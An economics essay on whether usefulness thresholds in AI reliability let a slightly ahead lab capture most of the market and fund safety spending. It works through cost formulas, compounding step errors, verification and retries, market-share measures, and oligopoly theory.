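# Usefulness thresholds in the demand for AI models, and what they mean for competition and the safety tax

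## What the threshold argument claims

A usefulness threshold is the reliability above which a buyer gains by giving a particular task to an AI model, where reliability means how often the model does the task correctly. For example, a firm might want a model to enter supplier invoices into its ledger. Using invented figures, suppose each correct entry saves the firm $3 of a clerk's time, after the model's fee, and each wrong one costs $30 to find and fix. A model that gets 90% of the invoices right loses the firm $300 per thousand invoices, because the firm saves $2,700 and spends $3,000 on corrections. A model that gets 92% right gains the firm $360 per thousand. The firm therefore has a reason to buy only the second model, although the two differ in reliability by just two percentage points.

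According to the threshold argument, if a small improvement can make a model useful to many buyers at once, an AI lab (a company that trains models) might win most of a market by being slightly ahead of its rivals. It might then use its profits to pay for safety measures that its rivals skip. This would matter a good deal because a common worry about a race between labs is that whoever spends time and money on safety falls behind.

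### How models are sold, and by whom

Suppliers measure the use of a model in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. People who chat with a model usually pay a monthly fee for a usage allowance. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives the example of Anthropic's plans, which cost from $20 to $200 a month. All of them offer the same family of models, but the more expensive plans provide more computing.

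Programs send work to a model through an application programming interface (API), and the supplier bills for it by the token. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). A job with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens therefore costs $2.40, which the customer owes whether or not the work is any good. Business customers who pay by usage in this way supplied about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn's report on the company's IPO prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

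As of December 2026, the main sellers of frontier models, the most capable models on sale at a given time, are Anthropic, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with its Gemini 4 family. They watch each other's prices closely. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9 at 20% below the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the price tracker ModelIndex.ai listed at $8 and $40, the same price as Fable 5.2 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

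None of the three companies publishes the trained parameters of these models, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so any company with enough computers can run the model and sell access at its own price. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, all from Chinese companies, are well-known examples. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that such models cap what the frontier labs can charge. They put the price of MiniMax M2.5 at $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

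Low prices and many sellers don't guarantee customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares the number of companies offering each open-weight model with the number of requests it receives, and finds that QwQ-32B had a fair number of sellers but few requests. The threshold argument offers one possible explanation for such cases, which is that even at a low price, a model isn't worth using if its errors cost more than its work saves.

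### Four claims in a chain

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Each task has a usefulness threshold.
2. Enough buyers have thresholds close together for total demand to jump when a model passes them.
3. The first lab across wins most of the market and keeps it for a time.
4. The resulting profit lets that lab pay a safety tax, the extra money, delay or lost capability that making a model safer costs its developer.

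Each claim could be false even if all the claims above it on the list are true, so it helps to consider separately what would support or undermine each one.

The invoice firm has a sharp threshold because errors are expensive and hard to spot. Many other tasks don't have this problem. Someone who asks a model for ten possible titles loses only a few seconds on each bad one, so a slightly better model is just slightly more useful. The clearest evidence for a threshold would be a single buyer who ignored models for some task, then started using one after a small gain in reliability with no change in price. If that buyer's use instead rose gradually with each improvement, there would be no meaningful threshold.

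Some buyers may also stay away no matter how reliable the models become. Garicano and Saa-Requejo imagine a tax authority that wants help finding fraud. Existing models can already do much of the analysis, but every decision against a taxpayer needs a legal justification and can be appealed, so a better model changes little.

Even if each firm has a sharp threshold, total demand may not jump. If 1,000 firms have thresholds spread evenly between 80% and 100% reliability, a rise from 90% to 92% brings in only 100 of them, and total demand climbs smoothly as reliability improves. If 600 of the thresholds lay between 90% and 92%, the same improvement would bring in 600 firms. The threshold argument depends on this kind of bunching, and the invoice example gives no reason to expect it.

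At least one formal model of the industry assumes something closer to the smooth case. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each further gain in quality adds less than the last to what buyers will pay. The paper mentions faster-than-linear growth as an "unconventional" alternative for readers who expect better models to be exceptionally transformative. Because the diminishing gains are an assumption, they are weak evidence for or against thresholds.

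A jump in total use after a release would be better evidence that thresholds are bunched together, provided the new model was only slightly more reliable than the old one and cost about the same. A much better or much cheaper model would cause the same jump even if thresholds were widely scattered, because it would pass many of them at once. The extra use must also be new rather than drawn from existing models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracks daily use around three model releases in early 2025 and finds that they differed in how much they expanded the market and how much they drew use from existing models.

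If total demand does jump, the lab that crosses the threshold first has the new buyers to itself until a rival crosses too. How long that takes depends on the lab's capability lead, the distance between its best model and its rivals' in performance or in months. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect such leads to shrink because each extra unit of computing power spent on training improves a model less. Once a rival has caught up, the first lab keeps its customers only if they find it hard to leave or if its newer models cross a further threshold that they care about. Many customers may have no further threshold. An essay in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that frontier models may come to exceed what most customers need, at which point the next improvement is not worth paying for.

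The switching cost is what a buyer loses in money, time or quality by moving to another model, and people disagree about its size. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call switching providers "a configuration change". That seems right for a program that sends single questions to a model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points instead to the prompts, guardrails and agentic workflows (chains of steps a model carries out largely by itself) that a business builds around one model and may have to adapt for another.

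Contracts can also raise the cost of leaving. Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but the company has been offering discounted token rates to those who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competing providers with no friction to protect them cut prices until none of them profits from serving customers. A lab whose model is the only one above a usefulness threshold can avoid this price competition until a competitor's model also clears the threshold.

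Recent evidence for the argument is mixed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that Anthropic pulled ahead in coding agents in late 2025 and early 2026, and that those agents contributed strongly to its revenue, much as the argument predicts. But in August, Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new flagship had won less business than expected. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter on new models and lower prices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized revenue was then the same at the end of November as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

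Azhar (2026) observed in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Customers evidently adopt better models quickly. If they would adopt a rival's better model just as quickly, Anthropic has to regain its lead every six months.

The best evidence for lasting capture would be a leader that kept a high share after a rival matched it on reliability and price. Losing that share within weeks of a rival's release would count against it. Something like this has just happened on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells many companies' models through one service. After Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, Google's share of combined spending on Google and Anthropic models there rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5% (Radar Digital, *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026*, 2026). OpenRouter's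 customers are probably among the most likely to switch, since the service is partly meant for comparing models.

### Four measures of market share

"Most of the market" can mean most of the customers, tokens, spending or profit, and these can move in different directions.

Multihoming, the use of several competing models or suppliers at once, makes customer counts harder to interpret. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on a small survey from August. In it, 75 enterprises used OpenAI's tools for building agents and 45 used Anthropic's, with firms that used both included in both counts. Only 53 named OpenAI's as their main platform, and 18 named Anthropic's. OpenAI therefore led by less than two to one in customers but by nearly three to one as the main supplier.

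Tokens come closer to measuring how much work models do, but a cheap token counts as much as an expensive one. If buyers used ten output tokens from MiniMax M2.5 for every one from Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax would have 91% of the two models' output tokens but, at the prices above, less than a third of the spending. Price cuts have a similar effect over time, since a lab can sell many more tokens without taking in more money.

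Spending is closer to what a lab earns, but a customer's bills don't always show who earns the money. McEachran (2026) reported in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers. A business that buys Claude from Amazon may appear in payment records as an Amazon customer.

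Profit can diverge the most. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion at an adjusted operating margin of 11% (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, 37% of the two companies' combined revenue, and made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp (*OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引*, 2026). The two profit figures are not strictly comparable because an adjusted margin leaves out some costs. Azhar thought payments to Anthropic's foundation might leave it with a slight loss for the quarter.

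A jump in use may also bring the winning lab less profit than expected. The invoice firm gains $360 per thousand invoices from the 92% model, so the lab can add at most 36 cents per invoice to its fee before the firm goes back to its clerk. A lab whose model has only just cleared a threshold can sell many tokens and still have little room to charge more for them.

### What the profit pays for

Safety testing takes staff and computing power, and it can delay a release. Safeguards can also remove abilities that some customers want. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. A lab with a capability lead can absorb a delay without reducing its profit, because a lab three months ahead can spend two months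 on testing and still release first. It has to cover the other costs of safety from its income.

A lab with plenty of income may still have little to spare. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that competition pushes labs to put every dollar back into training the next model. They cite the precedent of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and needed a rescue by 1980, after spending its earnings from the invention on staying ahead. Anthropic's accounts partly fit this concern. By Kahn's figures, it spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing to research and develop future models. It has also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases.

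A lab may also have the money for safety and choose to spend it on something else. The claim that higher profits lead to more safety would be stronger if a lab that pulled ahead then accepted delays or spent more on safety than its poorer rivals did, and kept its customers while doing so. Safety spending that stayed flat as profits grew would weaken the claim. Anthropic's prospectus left Mowshowitz doubtful about it. He reads the company as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and, beyond hosting outside evaluators, as willing to slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does the same.

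## How reliability turns into demand

Whether a buyer should give a job to a model depends on how often the model succeeds and on four amounts of money. Call the success rate p. A correct job is worth V to the buyer and a failed one costs L. Checking the work costs k, whether or not the work turns out to be right, and the model's price for the job is m. The buyer's average gain per job is then

pV − (1 − p)L − k − m

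and the model is worth using when this is zero or more. Solving for p gives the usefulness threshold:

threshold = (L + k + m) / (V + L)

For the invoice firm, V is $3 after the fee, L is $30 and there is no checking, so this comes to 30/33, or 90.9%. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) has nearly the same formula but adds terms for the buyer's time and the friction of using the system.

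*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on real work from 44 occupations, estimated such costs. An expert's time cost $361 on average to do one of the tasks and $86 to review a model's attempt. If the attempt is bad, the expert does the task as before, so success is worth $361 and failure costs nothing beyond the review. The threshold is therefore about 24%, or slightly more once the model's price is included, which was under a dollar per task even for GPT-5. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to a human expert's only 12.5% of the time, and trying it first would have made the tasks about 11% more expensive. They preferred o4-mini's work 29.1% of the time, and trying it first would have made the tasks about 6% cheaper. These models are long out of date, but experts still have to be paid for their time. The estimate leaves out disastrous mistakes that a reviewer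 misses, which would raise L and therefore the threshold.

The review in that example costs more than a hundred times as much as the model. Errors can easily cost more than the model too. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared models on hard mathematics questions and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the better buy once a wrong answer cost more than one cent. That assumes waiting costs the buyer nothing. If waiting costs $10 a minute, reasoning models are the better buy only when a wrong answer costs more than $10. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. If so, price cuts will attract fewer and fewer new buyers for work that needs careful checking, because the model's price is already a small part of what they pay.

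### What half a percentage point can do

Many jobs consist of a chain of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the whole job. If a job has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the job with probability p = rⁿ.

For a job of 100 steps with V = $100, L = $60 and k = $20, the threshold is 80/160, or 50%, before counting the model's price. A model that gets 99.0% of steps right completes 36.6% of the jobs and loses the buyer an average of $21.43 per job, so nobody would use it even if it were free. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right completes 60.6% of the jobs and gains the buyer an average of $16.92 per job, which is the most the lab could charge.

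A model that gets 99.5% of steps right is only half a percentage point more accurate than one that gets 99.0% right, but it makes half as many mistakes and can complete jobs about twice as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this. If a model gets each step right with probability r, the longest job it can complete with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(r) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99.0% accuracy and 138 steps at 99.5%.

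### Tests, retries and checking

A buyer can often change the job instead of waiting for a better model. The table gives the buyer's average gain per job after several such changes, before subtracting the model's price.

| Change to the job | 99.0% model | 99.5% model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$21.43 | $16.92 |
| Checking becomes free | −$1.43 | $36.92 |
| A failure costs $30 instead of $60 | −$2.42 | $28.75 |
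| The buyer splits the job in half and checks each half | $16.80 | $44.53 |
| An automatic test catches half of the wrong steps, and the model retries those once | $16.44 | $44.41 |
| An automatic test catches every wrong step, and the model retries those once | $78.41 | $79.60 |

The split assumes that each half has half the value and half the costs. The last two rows assume that tests and retries are free and that a retry succeeds as often as a first attempt.

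Free checking doesn't quite make the weaker model worth using, because its failures alone cost more than its successes bring in. A mediocre automatic test does, and makes it almost as valuable as the stronger model is without one. With a perfect test, the stronger model is worth only $1.19 more per job than the weaker one, down from about $38 at the start.

*The Task Frontier Race* (2026), an unsigned theory paper without data, works out how reliable each step has to be when a model may retry its visible mistakes. If the buyer needs the whole job to succeed with probability s and the model may retry each step a times, the required step reliability is

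1 − (1 − s^(1/n))^(1/(1 + a))

To reach the 50% threshold on the 100-step job, a model needs a success rate per attempt at each step of 99.3% with no retries, 91.7% with one retry per step and 81% with two. So in a job where software can spot the errors, a model well behind the frontier may be good enough.

Retries help much less when a person has to judge every attempt. In the GDPval calculation, an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough pays, on average, the cost of one attempt and its review divided by the model's success rate. That is less than $361 only if the success rate is above 24%, the same threshold as with a single attempt. Retrying increases the loss from using a model below that threshold and the saving from using one above it. With GPT-4o, repeated attempts would have nearly doubled the cost of the tasks, while with GPT-5 they would have cut it by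 almost 40%, compared with about 15% for a single attempt.

A buyer may also stop checking. Suppose a failure in the 100-step job costs $300 when nobody reviews the work, because the buyer discovers it much later. Then it pays to use the model with checking once it completes 50% of jobs, and to drop the checking once it completes 91.7%. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive the same pattern from a more general model, in which a worker switches abruptly between doing a task by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without. The switches are abrupt because the gain from delegating is proportional to the share of the work delegated, so it's best to delegate all of it or none. The switching points depend on how good the worker is at spotting errors, so two people with the same AI model and task may sensibly make opposite choices.

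This affects whether a leading lab can keep its customers. A buyer who checks everything gains $1.60 per job from each extra percentage point of success, and can never gain more than $80 per job. Past 91.7%, the buyer stops checking, and each extra point is worth $4. Someone who already uses a model may therefore reach a second threshold, above which they care more about reliability. Cheaper checking raises that threshold. If checking cost $5 instead of $20, the model would become useful at 40.6%, but the buyer would keep checking until it reached 97.9%.

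*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports a small experiment on this kind of switch, with an AI model as the checker. The model reviewed short financial briefs that might contain a wrong figure. Its instructions gave the error rate of the drafts, the time needed to look up each of nine lines (3 minutes), and the time lost for each error it let through (10 hours). With those figures, a full check saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. In 96% of the reviews, the model looked up either nothing or everything. It usually looked up nothing at an error rate of 2%, and always looked up everything at 10% and above. The switch was sharp, but the model had been given all the relevant figures, which few human buyers have.

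The same experiment shows that a buyer acts on how reliable it believes a model to be. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, although 30% were, the reviewer mostly stopped checking, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer had the true rate. Estimating high reliability well takes many checks. By Lijo's calculation, a buyer who wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong needs to check 352 in a row without finding an error. A buyer with a threshold that high may not notice which of two good models has passed it.

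### When errors are not independent

The formula p = rⁿ assumes that mistakes in different steps are independent. In practice, they often cluster in the hard jobs. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of the 100-step jobs and has a 98% chance of getting each step right in the other half. It still averages 99.0% per step, but it now completes 56.6% of the jobs instead of 36.6%, and the buyer gains $10.61 per job instead of losing $21.43. Clustering helps because a job with five mistakes is no worse for this buyer than a job with one.

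A buyer who can recognise the easy jobs does better still by giving the model only those. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses a "blind" user, who can't tell in advance where the model will fail. That user has to accept or reject the model on its average performance, so there is one sharp threshold for using it. A buyer who can tell the jobs apart starts with the easiest and adds others as models improve, so even a single buyer's use can grow gradually.

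Retries help less when errors are correlated, since a model that misunderstood a step may well misunderstand it again. If it repeats half of its mistakes, a perfect test helps only about as much as the test in the table that misses half of all mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several attempts barely lengthened the jobs a model could do, as one would expect if the attempts tend to share mistakes.

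One mistake can also lead to others. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, a task so simple that most of them got the first step right almost every time. Even the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, was completing fewer than half of its runs by the 15th step. When the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more new errors. Versions that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem. For models that do have it, a test of single steps overstates how well they will cope with a long job.

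For ordinary office work, however, rⁿ seems to greatly overstate how much reliability falls as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of model answers on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task, from people experienced in the work. The models' answers were usable without edits on 60% of the tasks. When a task took a person ten times as long, this share fell by only 6.6 percentage points. If ten times the length meant ten times as many independent steps, it would have fallen from 60% to 0.6%. The evaluation group METR had found a relationship about four times as steep on software and research tasks, so the 100-step example is probably a better guide to coding agents than to most writing or analysis. Part of the difference may come from how the tasks were set up, though. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary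 information in the prompt and asked for at most 700 words, so a task that takes a person two days may not have involved a long chain of steps for the model.

### From one buyer to a whole market

As models improve, total demand rises faster when more usefulness thresholds lie just above what the models can already do, so it jumps only where many thresholds are close together. Jobs vary in length, which spreads the thresholds out.

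Suppose every buyer has the same costs as in the 100-step example, but their jobs differ in length. Raising per-step reliability from 99.0% to 99.5% makes the model worth using for jobs of between 69 and 138 steps. If lengths range from 1 step to 10,000, with as many jobs between 10 and 100 steps as between 100 and 1,000, the share of jobs worth giving to a model rises from 46.0% to 53.5%. Each of the next two halvings of the error rate adds another 7.5 points. The total number of jobs given to models therefore rises steadily, even though each buyer switches from no use to full use all at once.

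If tokens grow in proportion to steps, however, total token use in this example roughly doubles each time the error rate halves, because the newly won jobs are the longest so far. So a surge in tokens after a release may just mean that the new model can handle longer jobs, and doesn't show that buyers' thresholds are bunched together.

Costs spread the thresholds out further. The examples so far have thresholds of 24%, 50% and 90.9%, mostly because the costs of errors and checks differ so much. Success rates also rise gradually. Mertens and colleagues estimate that between mid-2024 and late 2025 the best models gained 8 to 10 percentage points a year, on short and long tasks alike. They call this pattern a "rising tide", in contrast to "crashing waves" that make a narrow group of tasks feasible all at once. At the estimated pace, a model would need at least four years to get from the 50%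 threshold to the invoice firm's 90.9%.

A rising tide makes smooth demand more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because many buyers could still share a threshold. For example, a software company that builds a model into its product decides on behalf of all its customers. A regulator or an insurer might set one accuracy standard for a whole industry. A better testing tool could lower the thresholds of everyone who writes code, making a model already on sale suddenly useful to them. Anyone who believes the threshold argument should look for jumps in demand where many buyers' choices depend on one decision or one tool.

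Some demand may have no ceiling. *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned theoretical draft, contrasts households, which have a fixed set of everyday tasks, with businesses that can choose how long a task to attempt. Once a model does the household's tasks well, more reliability adds almost nothing. A business responds to a better model by attempting longer tasks. In the draft's model, where checking and failure cost nothing, the best task length doubles whenever the error rate per step halves. If a task's value is proportional to its length, the value the business gets also doubles. These businesses would keep paying for improvements, but their demand would grow smoothly, because they can lengthen their tasks with each improvement instead of waiting for a model that can do a fixed task.

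### What current training budgets imply about demand

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Sophie Hao of Boston University and William Merrill of the Allen Institute for AI assume that each buyer has a quality threshold, or "reservation quality," and pays only for a model that meets it. Quality here is a general measure that rises with a model's size and training data, not the success rate on a particular job.

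Hao and Merrill assume that the number of buyers with a reservation quality near q follows a power law, proportional to 1/q^(1+γ). The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly that number falls as q rises. At γ = −1 it stays constant, so equal gains in quality bring in equal numbers of buyers. At γ = 0 it halves whenever q doubles. The highest price the lab can charge for a token is proportional to the number of buyers it has reached, and the price falls as it sells more tokens. The lab then chooses the model size, the amount of training data and the number of tokens that maximize its profit.

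The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to figures that Hao and Merrill take from the research group Epoch AI. In their model, growth of at most 4.1-fold a year is justified at γ = 0, so the labs would be overspending. At γ = −1, growth of up to 7.6-fold is justified. Fivefold growth breaks even at a γ of about −0.77, where a doubling of quality thins out the remaining buyers by only about 15%, so demand grows almost in proportion to quality. But with the scaling figures the paper uses, doubling quality takes roughly ten times the model size and ten times the data, or a hundred times the computing power.

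Hao and Merrill infer the figure of −0.77 by asking what demand would have to look like for current spending to make sense. It is not a measurement of demand, and the labs may be misjudging their market. The calculation also uses an upper limit on profitable growth. If the true optimum is lower, buyers would have to thin out even more slowly to justify the spending. The model can't be used to tell whether thresholds bunch together, because it assumes a power law, which is smooth.

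The other big simplification is that there is only one lab. A monopolist that improves its model can charge everyone more, including buyers who were happy with the old version. A lab with a rival can do this only to the extent that the rival's model is a poor substitute. At γ = −0.77 and high levels of quality, a rival with 90% of the leader's quality could serve about 92% of the leader's buyers. The leader would have only the remaining 8% to itself, and the rival's price would affect how much it could charge the rest.

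Competition may also explain the spending. *The Task Frontier Race* divides a lab's return on a better model into the value of newly feasible tasks and the revenue the lab takes from rivals or stops them from taking. The second part can make an investment profitable even when the first is close to zero. Training budgets may therefore be growing fivefold a year because labs are competing for existing customers. If so, that growth is weak evidence of how many new customers a slightly better model would attract.

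### Where cheaper models catch up

*The Task Frontier Race* also considers which markets a leader can hold. It classifies tasks by their length and by how much error they tolerate, because a model can fail by losing track in a long chain of steps or by making one irreversible mistake. Writing advertising copy and setting a dose of medicine are both short tasks, but errors are much less tolerable in the dose. Coding is long but forgiving, since programmers can run tests and go back to an earlier version, while drug discovery is both long and unforgiving.

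In this model, a buyer picks the cheaper system when the saving exceeds the value of the leader's extra successes. The earlier table shows how much this choice depends on the job. If a follower charges $2 less per job for the 99.0% model than the leader does for the 99.5% one, a buyer with a perfect test chooses the follower, while a buyer with no test chooses the leader.

The paper predicts that open-weight and other cheap models will catch up fastest on long, forgiving tasks, where tools, tests and retries make up for a weaker model. Followers can also train small models on records of successful runs, and forgiving tasks produce many useful records because failures are visible and do little harm. Leaders should be able to charge higher prices for longer on unforgiving tasks, unless someone builds a reliable external check that makes those tasks forgiving too. The paper expects a permanent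 lead to be most likely on tasks that are both long and unforgiving, because a better underlying model also makes its tools more effective and brings in more data from customers.

Task length and tolerance of error aren't really independent, as the paper acknowledges, because a longer chain of steps needs each step to be more reliable. The paper also gives no estimate of how long catching up takes, which makes its prediction hard to test. Coding, for example, is among its standard examples of a forgiving task, yet Anthropic's lead there brought in months of revenue before OpenAI began to narrow the gap. One could cite the narrowing as evidence for the theory or the earlier revenue as evidence against it.

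## When a small lead wins most of a market

Suppose two labs sell models for the 100-step job from the last section. All the buyers have the same costs as before, and running either model costs its lab $2 per job. The leader's model gets 99.5% of steps right, which makes it worth $16.92 per job to a buyer before the lab's price. The rival's model gets 99.3% right, so it completes 49.5% of the jobs, just under the 50% threshold. A buyer would lose $0.74 per job by using it even if it were free, so the rival gets no customers. The leader can charge up to $16.92 per job, which leaves it $14.92 after the cost of running the model.

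If the rival improves to 99.4%, its model is worth $7.65 per job. The rival can cut its price to $2 without losing money, which would leave the buyer $5.65 better off. The leader has to match that, so it can charge at most $11.27. It still wins every buyer, but its profit falls by 38%, to $9.27 per job.

| Rival's accuracy per step | Worth of the rival's model to the buyer | Leader's highest price | Leader's profit per job |
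|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | −$0.74 | $16.92 | $14.92 |
| 99.4% | $7.65 | $11.27 | $9.27 |
| 99.45% | $12.17 | $6.75 | $4.75 |
| 99.5% | $16.92 | $2.00 | $0 |

The leader has all the customers, tokens and spending until the rival catches up, so the amount of competition it faces would show in its profit but not in its market share. Once the rival's model is worth more than it costs to run, the leader's profit is the difference between what the two models are worth to the buyer.

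Oddly, the 99.4% rival in this example holds down the leader's price without selling anything. It earns no money to fund its next model, so it needs investors or another business to keep it going. If it left the market, the leader could go back to charging $16.92. Real rivals do have customers, and some older economic theory explains how a leader and a follower can both make money.

### Superstars and second-best firms

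Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives two reasons why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. First, worse performances are poor substitutes for better ones, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one. Second, a recording or broadcast reaches an extra listener at almost no cost, so the best performer can serve a huge audience. Together these make earnings rise faster than talent. Perri's *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (2012) argues that a few firms can take most of an industry's earnings even when Rosen's conditions don't hold, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings.

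Low costs apply fairly well to AI, since a lab trains a model once and can then serve another customer for the price of the computing. Poor substitution applies only to some tasks. With a perfect automatic test, several mediocre attempts do add up to a good one, which is why a lead of half a percentage point was worth only $1.19 per job in that case. Rosen's argument fits the invoice firm, whose errors are hard to spot, much better than it fits a programmer with a good set of tests.

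Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, studied vertical differentiation, meaning a quality difference that all buyers rank the same way. In their model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. Each buyer buys one unit or none, and richer buyers will pay more for quality. Production costs nothing, and incomes are spread evenly from a to b, where b is between two and four times a. Exactly two firms enter, choose different qualities, and both make a profit. If their products were too similar, a price war would eliminate both firms' profits.

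When the two qualities are close, the better firm's share of the customers is

(2b − a) / 3(b − a)

Quality doesn't appear in this formula, so if the richest buyer has three times the income of the poorest, the leader gets 83% of the customers whether its product is 1% or 2% better. Both firms' profits, though, are roughly proportional to the gap in quality, so a firm with a tiny lead can win most of the market and still earn very little. With a 1% lead, the better firm takes about 96% of the two firms' combined profit, but its profit would nearly double if its lead grew to 2%.

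If a third firm enters, the worst of the three sells nothing even at a price of zero. All three then choose the highest quality available and nobody makes a profit, so the third firm stays out. This result depends on the narrow range of incomes. By the same reasoning, each further firm needs the range to double again, so if the richest buyer had 100 times the income of the poorest, the market could have room for up to seven firms. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* gives a version of the model in which buyers differ so much in what they will pay that a bigger market always attracts more firms. Buyers of AI range from students to banks, and probably differ by more than a factor of four.

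A separate condition concerns costs. Shaked and Sutton (1983) showed in *Natural Oligopolies* that the number of firms stays limited, however large the market becomes, if all buyers would choose the best product when every product sold at its running cost. They expected this in industries where quality comes mainly from research and other fixed costs, and training a model is a fixed cost. But a lab can also make a model more reliable by having it reason for longer on each job, which raises the running cost. If that cost rises steeply enough, some buyers would prefer the cheaper model even with both priced at running cost, and there may be room for many sellers. The theory therefore fits a lead from better training more closely than one from using more computing power on each job.

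The 1982 model assumes that any firm can choose the highest quality for free, which clearly isn't true of AI labs. Shaked and Sutton say that which firm ends up with the highest quality is outside the scope of such a model. A lab has to work out how to match the leader, and while it can't, three or more labs can compete with at least one still earning something.

### What breaks a leader's hold

Models may have different strengths, so that buyers rank them differently. This is called horizontal differentiation. Suppose half of the 100-step jobs are programming and half are legal work, and each of two labs has a model that gets 99.5% of steps right in its own speciality and 99.4% in the other. Each lab can then charge $16.92 and serve half of the market, earning $14.92 per job, or $7.46 averaged over the whole market. To win the other half, it would have to cut its price to $7.65 for everyone,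 and would earn only $5.65 per job. So neither lab wins most of the sales, but each makes 80% as much as a leader that serves every customer and has a 99.4% rival. *Demand for LLMs* makes the general point that under horizontal differentiation, a lab without the most capable model can still attract plenty of demand at a price above cost.

A market splits when models are good at different things. Differences between buyers' tasks aren't enough by themselves. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, consider one seller whose customers have many tasks and value accuracy differently on each. Under a convenient assumption about how accuracy depends on tokens, a single number sums up each customer, and customers with the same number buy the same total amount of tokens even if their tasks have nothing in common.

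Multihoming, where buyers use more than one model, can also split the market, even if one model is better at everything. Suppose buyers also have 10-step jobs, each with a tenth of the value and costs of a 100-step job. On these, the 99.5% model is worth only $1.52 more per hundred steps than the 99.4% model, compared with $9.27 on the 100-step jobs. A buyer with a router, software that picks a model for each request, will send the short jobs to the rival if the leader charges much more for them.

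A lab that bills by the token can't easily charge more for tokens in long jobs. If half of all steps are in long jobs, the leader can earn $9.27 per hundred steps on that half or $1.52 on everything, so it does better to let the short jobs go. It then averages $4.64 per hundred steps over the whole market. If each buyer had to choose one model for all its work, the leader could have earned $5.40. Routing has cost it half of its tokens but only 14% of its profit. (It could also win back some of the short jobs with a cheaper model of its own, as most labs try to do.)

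Limited computing capacity has a similar effect. If the leader has enough chips for only 60% of the 100-step jobs, the other buyers can get only the 99.4% model, and the rival can charge them up to $7.65 instead of $2. If it does, the leader can go back to charging $16.92. The leader then earns an average of $8.95 over the whole market, almost as much as it would earn by serving everyone at a price of $11.27. The rival might sometimes cut its price to win more jobs, so the leader would probably earn somewhat less.

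Capacity also affects how many firms can survive. Lahmandi-Ayed proves in *Natural Oligopolies* that the limit on the number of firms holds when a firm's average cost falls as it produces more, but can fail when average cost rises. A lab short of chips may well have rising average costs, because each extra customer means renting more expensive computers or making everyone wait.

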